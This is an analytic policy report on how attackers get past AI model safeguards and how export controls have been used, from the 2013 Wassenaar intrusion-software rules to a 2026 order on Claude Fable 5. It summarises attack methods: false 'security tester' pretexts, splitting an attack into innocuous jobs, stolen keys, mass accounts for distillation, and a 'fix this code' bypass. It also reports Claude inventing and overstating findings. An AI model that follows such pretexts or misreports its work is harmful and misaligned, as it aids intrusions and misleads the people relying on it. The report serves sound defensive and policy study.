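Campbell and colleagues tested safeguards only on honest students, so their study can't show whether attackers get through more easily than students do. Most public evidence on attackers comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they banned and what their users were doing. These attackers lie to a model about the purpose of their work, reach it through stolen or resold accounts, or move to a model with weaker safeguards. A state espionage group told the best-documented lie, and most published cases of stolen access involve criminals.

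### A state group posing as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

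The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and that it was helping with defensive testing. They also built software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to separate copies of Claude, so each job looked legitimate by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this weakness, arguing that the malice lies in how an attacker combines ordinary steps.

The students in the competition study got more refusals when they said their work was authorised, yet a similar claim helped state hackers. The results come from different models, and a professional group can reword its story until it works. Even so, the hackers' case supports Linder and colleagues' advice to ignore what users say about their intentions.

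Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. At peak, the group sent several requests per second, too many for people to have directed individually. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack for it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People still chose the targets and decided which data to steal. The 80–90% estimate doesn't measure how much less the group would have achieved without Claude. Most of the group's tools were freely available security-testing programs, which a well-funded group could have hired people to run.

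Claude also slowed the operators down by overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results before using them.

The lie had worked on the model, which was given one small job at a time. Anthropic could see the whole series of jobs, and it eventually detected the campaign because the group kept the attack going for so long. The company spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

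The discovery came too late for the organisations that the group had already entered, because closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from their networks. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to those networks to other teams.

The GTG-1002 case supports monitoring more than it supports refusals. This matters to the hospital analyst because a developer can monitor her account without interrupting her work, unless it mistakes her for an attacker. It also fits Saxe's view that defenders should get the best tools and the monitoring should stay.

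### Stolen keys and resold accounts

A customer's software usually reaches a hosted model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. Someone who steals a key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the requests appear to come from the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives several examples. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with political aims) used stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

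In one case, ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft in only hours. If a company takes weeks to notice a stolen key, its monitoring can limit the number of victims but can't protect the first ones.

Attackers who don't steal access can buy it. Google describes professional services that give them anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that register one account after another and exploit free trials. Bans don't last long in this market. A platform for virologists that relied on resellers was back within days after Anthropic banned it in May 2026. Buyers can also be defrauded. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it said was Claude, but passed the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' login details for resale.

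A stolen or resold account gets an attacker past bans and regional blocks, but the model still refuses whatever it would refuse the account's owner. To get around those refusals, the attacker needs either a false pretext or an account with verified access, which would have looser safeguards. Anthropic says some groups now target AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to reach restricted models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. Every attempt failed, so withholding the model kept it from at least one determined attacker.

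State hackers were using Claude over the same months. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer did. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described one of the methods, an attack through hotel wifi, in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for that method.

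Anthropic concludes that skill no longer distinguishes state groups from criminals. OpenAI had found both using its service a year earlier. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used ChatGPT to develop password stealers and a program for controlling other people's computers. OpenAI also banned accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and scripting and whose activity matched Chinese intelligence priorities.

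OpenAI and Google have differed on how much attackers gain from AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers were using its models to speed up old methods and weren't gaining new offensive abilities. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", citing malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs.

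Anthropic's 2026 cases mostly support OpenAI's view, since the attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Exceptions include a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to find more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. But if attackers mainly want AI to do familiar work cheaply, a somewhat weaker model is often good enough, so substitutes are easier to find.

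### The 24,000 accounts used to copy Claude

Rival AI companies have evaded Anthropic's controls on a far larger scale than hackers have. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude through distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek.

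Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Refusals helped little here, because a request to analyse some data carefully is harmless by itself. Anthropic instead looked for repetition, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. It identified the companies from internet addresses and other technical records, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

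The copying continued after it was exposed. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for three companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but Anthropic's account controls were plainly leaky.

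This copying affects the objection because it can produce substitutes. Anthropic says Z.ai, which it calls Zhipu, used Claude's reasoning to train its GLM models. The GLM family includes GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face turned to in July. If the copying improved GLM-5.2, a leak in one restriction helped Hugging Face's responders get around another, and attackers can download the same model. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much GLM-5.2 gained. It also has an interest in the accusation, since it sells Claude and cites the copying as a reason to keep export controls on chips.

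Z.ai's staff also provide the clearest published example of safeguards pushing a determined user to other models. They tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up after its safeguards degraded the results. They then switched to two other hosted models, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. One developer's strict safeguards therefore achieve less when a competitor's are weak.

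A user who appears to have switched models may still be using the old one. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude while its customers believed they were using Kimi. Counting customers who left Claude for Moonshot's hosted service would have overstated the substitution rate, because some of them were still using Claude.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest published set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a network they had entered.

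Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much damage the attacker did or could have done. GTG-1002 scored 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The rise may mean that attackers are becoming more dangerous, and Guru and colleagues do see more of them asking for help inside live networks. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could also happen because low-risk attackers gave up. Out of 100 accounts at the earlier rate, 33 would be at medium risk or higher and 67 at low risk. If 41 of the low-risk users gave up or went elsewhere, possibly because safeguards were working, 33 of the remaining 59 accounts would be at medium risk or higher. The share would rise to 56% even if no attacker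 became more dangerous.

How Guru and colleagues chose accounts makes this harder to settle. They kept only those with enough recorded activity to identify the techniques used. Someone who asked for ransomware, was refused and never came back would probably have left too little to be included. The sample also excludes anything an attacker did after moving to an open-weight model, and any attacker Anthropic never caught. The 832 accounts could be most of the attackers on Claude or a small fraction of them.

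Threat reports can therefore show that some attackers get through, but not what share of blocked attackers find a substitute, a figure the earlier worked example depends on. The individual cases are even less representative, because companies choose which to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found.

The lack of cases on a particular model is also hard to interpret. Apart from the copying, Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on Fable or Mythos up to August 2026, and it credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing their ability to do harmful cyber work. But Fable had been public for less than three months and was suspended for part of that time after a disputed jailbreak, and Mythos was open only to vetted customers. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

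### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Cisco Talos thinks attackers hardly need to trick hosted models any more, because they can pick an open-weight model that doesn't refuse them, such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It also says that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own machines after hosted providers banned them, but gives no source. This may well have happened, and Anthropic would be unlikely to see it.

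Tests support the claim that open-weight safeguards are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. When AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, it helped with exploit development and offensive operations without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

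Open-weight models must also be capable enough to be useful to attackers. AISI estimated in July 2026 that they trail the frontier by four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind this estimate. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert. The other is a set of simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. The best-documented of these involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

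| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On the 32-step attack | Cost of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

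The open-weight models were also cheaper than either Opus model, which cost about $85 for a long run, but they did relatively worse on the long attack, which is closer to what GTG-1002 did. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders monitoring them, so even a model that completes the attack might fail against a well-protected company.

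Even with a lag of several months, downloadable models have probably caught up with the one used in a known attack. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in September 2025, two months before releasing Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Opus 4.5 on the simulated attack. So about nine months after the campaign, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model that was probably at least as good at this work as the one GTG-1002 had used. The group's software mostly connected a model to standard tools, so adapting it to another model may not have been difficult. If so, restrictions on hosted models can no longer prevent a campaign like that one.

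Safeguards may still keep the newest capabilities from attackers. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has measured, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match them. In a later test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models.

Anthropic was still finding hackers on Claude in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2 came out. Claude was probably better for long attacks, but hackers may also have had other reasons to use it. A hacker with a stolen key pays nothing, needs no hardware and hides behind a real customer, so he might prefer a hosted model even if an open-weight one were just as capable. He could also use both. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. If a hacker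 gives a hosted model the work it accepts and takes the rest elsewhere, his continued use of Claude would be weak evidence of how good the alternatives are.

Attackers who kept using Anthropic's models gave the company a chance to catch them, warn their victims and share what it learned. When safeguards drive attackers to run models on their own machines, the attackers lose some capability, but the developer can no longer see what they do. A developer would want to know which effect is larger before tightening its refusals, and the threat reports don't contain the evidence to work it out.

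### Attackers with less skill

Espionage groups and rival AI companies have money and patience. The case for leaky restrictions depends more on attackers who have neither, and less is known about them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes one who succeeded, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, but nobody counts the beginners who fail.

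*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers know little about how AI changes the risk from attackers below expert level. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to study this with a randomised trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and half without.

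AI made little measurable difference to whether participants completed an attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background, but the results were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue.

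Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, had to follow up three or more times. Aguirre and colleagues say that the refusals reduced participants' efficiency. But volunteers have agreed to attempt the task and presumably don't fear a ban or police investigation. The trial therefore can't show how many real beginners would have stopped at the first refusal, and the value of a leaky restriction depends mostly on that number.

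The models in the trial also became outdated quickly. A follow-up a month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), found that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive skills much more widely available than 2025 models did, even to people without special expertise. With a fully cooperative model, a beginner who would have failed in 2025 may now succeed, so a refusal that makes him give up prevents more harm than it used to. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, he will soon be able to get the April 2026 level of help from a model that doesn't refuse.

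## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013–2022

In 2013 a group of governments agreed to control exports of software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected, as critics of AI restrictions do now, that the controls would hinder people who protect computers. Governments later rewrote the controls to exempt much defensive work. The case therefore shows the extent to which better wording can reduce the burden on defenders.

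The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 member states in 2013. Its members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each writes the lists into its own export law. They can change an entry only by consensus. Bromley's *Human rights, the European Union and dual-use export controls* traces the 2013 entry on "intrusion software" to the Arab uprisings of 2011. Journalists and campaigners had reported that European and American companies were supplying surveillance systems to governments in the Middle East and North Africa, some of which used them in connection with torture and arbitrary arrest. Most of those systems weren't subject to export controls at the time.

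### A definition that also fitted defensive work

Under the 2013 entry, intrusion software is software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Spyware fits this definition, and so does the short program a researcher writes to prove that a flaw is real, because the definition describes what the code does regardless of who wrote it.

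The drafters partly anticipated this. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) explains that the entry defines intrusion software but doesn't control it directly, so a traveller whose phone is infected needs no licence to cross a border. The controls apply to products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the know-how for developing it.

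Defenders exchange both the controlled software and the controlled know-how. The controls did not cover a malware sample alone, but analysts also share the programs criminals use to direct botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) warned that the original wording could seriously hinder that sharing. Know-how for developing intrusion software could include an explanation of how to exploit a flaw, which researchers send to foreign software makers to help them fix their products.

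### The US proposal of May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, proposed to apply the entry strictly. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required exporters to get a licence for every destination except Canada. It would have controlled penetration-testing tools, as well as know-how that included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The bureau could also have asked applicants for source code.

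Under a rule it proposed in 2015, the US Commerce Department would normally have refused an export licence for any product that could use a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. These flaws are valuable to spyware vendors, but they are also the ones that researchers most need to report.

The bureau admitted that it didn't know how the rule would affect businesses and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. It received almost 300 comments. Google (2015) said it might need tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover its emails, bug-tracking systems and some conversations about flaws. The bureau had said it wouldn't control information about a flaw or its causes, but Google disputed that reading of the text. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College with strong ties to industry, commented that the rule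 would directly affect his research and was still too broad and too vague after the bureau's clarifications.

US export rules don't apply to published information. A researcher would have needed no licence to post a working exploit online, where any attacker could copy it, but might have needed one to send it privately to a foreign company that could fix the flaw.

Some of the trouble came from the American draft rather than the Wassenaar entry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Britain's version didn't affect vulnerability reporting or try to control exploits themselves, and argued that the US proposal ignored protections in Wassenaar's general notes. Even supporters of controls wanted changes. Privacy International said in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for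 research. Its recommendations to the bureau asked for controls based on who would use a product and for what.

### HP leaves a hacking contest

The comments were predictions, many from companies that would have had to pay for compliance. The best-documented effect on actual research was in Japan, which had already adopted the Wassenaar wording. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative ran Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for demonstrating attacks on popular devices. In September 2015 HP withdrew from the mobile version in Tokyo. Its organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called this "the first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, Ruiu (2015) said the contest would continue and asked for other sponsors.

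HP blamed its withdrawal as sponsor of a hacking contest on "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses", according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Contestants may still be correcting their exploits at the event, so a sponsor can't describe everything in a licence application months ahead. In an article copied on MacSurfer, Ars Technica asked what rules would apply if someone finished an exploit in Japan and then carried it to the United States on a memory stick.

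*Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports that HP's lawyers spent more than $1 million researching the rules. That figure comes from Ruiu, not HP. But HP plainly had far more legal help than an independent researcher would, and it still decided not to take part in Pwn2Own.

The effect varied by country and didn't last. HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that March, and Ruiu said Canada's rules were clearer and easier to follow. The Zero Day Initiative held the mobile contest in Tokyo in November 2017, offering more than $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo*). Wassenaar's members didn't agree to exempt defensive work until the following month, so the old wording made the contest harder to run but not impossible.

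The Commerce Department withdrew its 2015 draft after the comments, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, so no American researcher ever needed a licence under it. The United States then asked the other members to change the Wassenaar entry itself. Because some states resisted, the members agreed to only minor adjustments in 2016. They agreed to the main changes in December 2017.

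### Changing the test to purpose and recipient

Katie Moussouris, who later campaigned over the June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5, was one of two outside technical experts in the talks. The bureau's *Information Security Controls* (2021), in the Federal Register, sets out what changed:

| | 2013 entry | After December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For its "generation, command and control, or delivery" |
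| Know-how | No exemption for defensive work | Controls "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'" |
| Software updates | No exemption | Exempts products limited to basic updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises |

The first change narrowed the range of products controlled, because much ordinary security software communicates with malicious code but much less of it directs that code. The second change helped researchers more. Vulnerability disclosure means sharing or analysing a flaw with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", and doing so "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". A researcher can now send details of how an exploit works to the company that will fix the flaw, but may need a licence to send the same details to a spyware vendor. Incident response similarly covers sending "necessary information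 on a cybersecurity incident" to the people dealing with it.

Linder and colleagues advise AI models to ignore users' stated intentions, but export law can use purpose as a test because an exporter chooses the recipient and is legally responsible for that choice. Governments also kept the right to check that anyone using the exemption qualifies for it. A model that has access only to a conversation can't choose who receives its help or check whether they qualify.

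The exemption covers know-how but not products. An analyst could explain to a foreign colleague how a botnet worked, but she might still need a licence to send him the program that controlled it.

The United States dealt with products separately, through a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without a licence. The bureau published the rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision. ACE doesn't cover exports to a few embargoed countries. Except for some incident work, it also doesn't cover government customers in a longer list of countries that includes Israel and Taiwan. In certain countries it excludes most private customers too, but banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can still receive most of the controlled items,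 and private customers can receive items for disclosure or incident response.

Exporters also can't use ACE if they have reason to know that someone will use the product on a system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". This condition separates penetration-testing tools from very similar government spyware, because a company that hires testers has authorised them to break in, while a spyware target hasn't authorised anyone. Selling the spyware therefore requires a licence even if the buyer is a police force acting legally.

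### A smaller burden, mostly on compliance staff

The bureau estimated that the 2021 rule would cost exporters $2,520 a year, based on 170 extra licence applications taking 29.6 minutes each at $30 an hour. In 2015 Google had predicted that it alone would need to submit thousands of applications. Both had a stake in their estimates, but the gap is so large that the exemptions and ACE almost certainly removed most of the licensing burden. The 2021 rule also drew only 12 comments.

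The $2,520 estimate covers the time spent completing forms but leaves out the time spent working out whether a form is necessary. The bureau counted no paperwork cost for ACE, although it expected about 1,010 shipments of newly controlled items a year to qualify. If exporters spent one hour checking each of those shipments, at the bureau's rate of $30 an hour, the checks would cost $30,300 a year, about twelve times the official estimate. One commenter called the estimate far too low, but the bureau replied that nobody had supplied data for a better one.

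The checks can be difficult. The law firm DLA Piper, writing for exporters who might become its clients, thought ACE depended so much on the facts of each export that it would help with only a narrow range of them (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2021). Two commenters noted that a customer might count as both a government body and a favoured user. A public hospital could be an example, since ACE favours medical institutions but restricts many government customers. The bureau responded by listing the kinds of organisation that count as government.

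Another company said that firms would have to check whether a foreign bug hunter worked for a government before communicating with them, and that this would discourage cooperation. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2022), the bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but it kept the requirement, saying that a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools through someone acting on its behalf. This is a reasonable answer, but the burden remains wherever a recipient's government ties are unclear.

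Researchers also remained unsure whether the exemptions covered information shared before an incident. Commenters complained that exploits shared for general research or prevention might not qualify. The bureau said that much of this sharing wasn't controlled anyway and promised to explain further in its FAQ. By February 2022 the FAQ had at least two dozen questions, including whether researchers could routinely share flaws or use controlled material in training (Bureau of Industry and Security (2022)). A large company can pay someone to study the answers, but an independent researcher has to study them herself or give up on a foreign collaboration.

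### Hacking Team and its government licence

Hacking Team, a Milan company, sold governments software that could read all the data on a target's device and switch on its camera. The 2013 entry was meant to control vendors like this. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* describes how Italy treated the company.

In March 2014 the campaign group sent the Italian government evidence that Hacking Team's software was in use in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. The economic development ministry then used a national power to require a licence for each of the company's exports. Hacking Team lobbied senior officials and warned that the requirement could destroy the company. In January 2015 the European Union's version of the Wassenaar controls took effect. Three months later the ministry gave Hacking Team a single licence to sell in 46 countries,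 including Egypt, Bahrain, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*.

Hacking Team therefore had more freedom under the new international controls than under the earlier national measure. That summer, hackers published its internal files, including its customer list, but the ministry left the licence in place. The company could still legally sell spyware to Egypt in September, when HP withdrew from the Tokyo contest because of the Wassenaar rules.

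This comparison is the case's strongest support for the objection, but the ministry chose to permit the sales when it could have stopped them, so Hacking Team hadn't evaded the control. Stricter licensing decisions would have prevented the sales without changing what researchers could do.

The ministry revoked the licence at the end of March 2016, citing "changed political circumstances", according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Relations with Egypt had deteriorated after Giulio Regeni, an Italian researcher, was tortured and murdered in Cairo. Hacking Team now needed a separate licence for each country outside the EU. The company said it expected to get them, and Privacy International warned that little prevented the ministry from granting them.

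The revocation is the clearest evidence that the controls restrained an abusive vendor, but it is modest evidence, because the revocation made sales harder without banning them. Hacking Team had also cancelled its contract with Sudan, but it did so after enquiries from United Nations investigators monitoring an arms embargo, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the intrusion-software entry worked. Another vendor, Gamma Group, reportedly moved its intrusion-software work to countries outside Wassenaar. Bromley says that most surveillance companies appear to have accepted the controls, but Hacking Team accepted them and still sold to repressive governments.

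Supporters of licensing can reply that it gave Italy a way to act once it wanted to. Hacking Team also had to report its destinations to the ministry, so officials could see where the software went even when they allowed the sales. The 2017 exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response did not change this, because selling spyware to a police force is neither. They reduced the burden on researchers without making it easier for a company like Hacking Team to export.

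## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, without first publishing a draft for comment. In 2015 it had published a draft on intrusion software, which it withdrew after security researchers objected. Within two days of the 2026 order, security professionals told the department that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The controls lasted 18 days.

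### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two were the same model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions, and Mythos went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

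Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

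On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department withdrew the order.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China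 and Russia.

The second ground fits poorly, because the order covered nationals of every country. It's also unclear whether anyone exported anything. A person who uses a hosted model sends questions and gets answers, but never receives the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only if the company releases the technology itself. The department said in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and three of its opinions from 2009 to 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls.

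The department might reply that users can copy a model through distillation, as Anthropic's Chinese rivals did. The essay argues that export law doesn't treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and the department withdrew it a week later.

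### "Fix this code"

Amazon hasn't published its researchers' report. Anthropic showed it privately to Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Her description in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* is the most detailed public account. The code that Fable refused to review but agreed to fix was a mix of open-source software with known flaws and new code with flaws that Amazon's researchers had planted.

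Moussouris argues that this wasn't a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She adds that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making Fable worse at repairing software. She is right that a model can't fix a flaw it hasn't found. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to spot flaws by pasting in somebody else's code, asking for a repair and seeing what had changed. So most people who make the request are doing ordinary defensive work, but some could use the answer in an attack.

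Anthropic says that in one case Fable also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Moussouris's post doesn't mention. Alex Stamos, who led the campaign against the order, told Axios that this ability to write a "proof of concept" seemed to be what alarmed the White House (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). A proof of concept can give an attacker a blueprint, but it also shows a security team what to protect. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack that runs by itself.

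Anthropic then gave the same material to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is the best evidence against the order, although it comes from the company that the order targeted. It shows that Amazon's researchers could have got the same results without Fable. But flaws that Haiku can exploit are too easy to reveal what the same technique could get from Fable on harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

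### The case for the order

The government's best argument starts from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had kept Mythos from the public because of the damage it could do if misused. Fable 5 put a model of that class on general sale, with safeguards as the main protection. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because they didn't surpass the level Mythos had set (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). On this view, the fact that someone had got past the safeguards on a stronger model within days of its launch mattered far more than GPT-5.5's ability to repair the same code.

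Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials to complain. A White House official told POLITICO that the National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)). According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026), the agency believed that users could remove Fable's safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials made the stronger claim that the companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that is true, Moussouris's account describes only a small part of the problem. Anthropic denies it and says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

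Officials may also have worried about Mythos before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports one unnamed person's claim that the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in its talks about the jailbreak.

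If officials believed all this, a short suspension was a reasonable precaution. Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on in a day, but if an attacker had already used it to find flaws, nobody could undo that. The two sides disagree about whether the company had a chance to act before the order. A senior White House official described the order as a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and shared no details of the threat.

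Most of the evidence is secret. The public can't read Amazon's report, the NSA's review, the other companies' findings or whatever evidence pointed to China, and Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons. Withholding a working jailbreak makes sense, but a summary of how much it unlocked would have done little to help an attacker.

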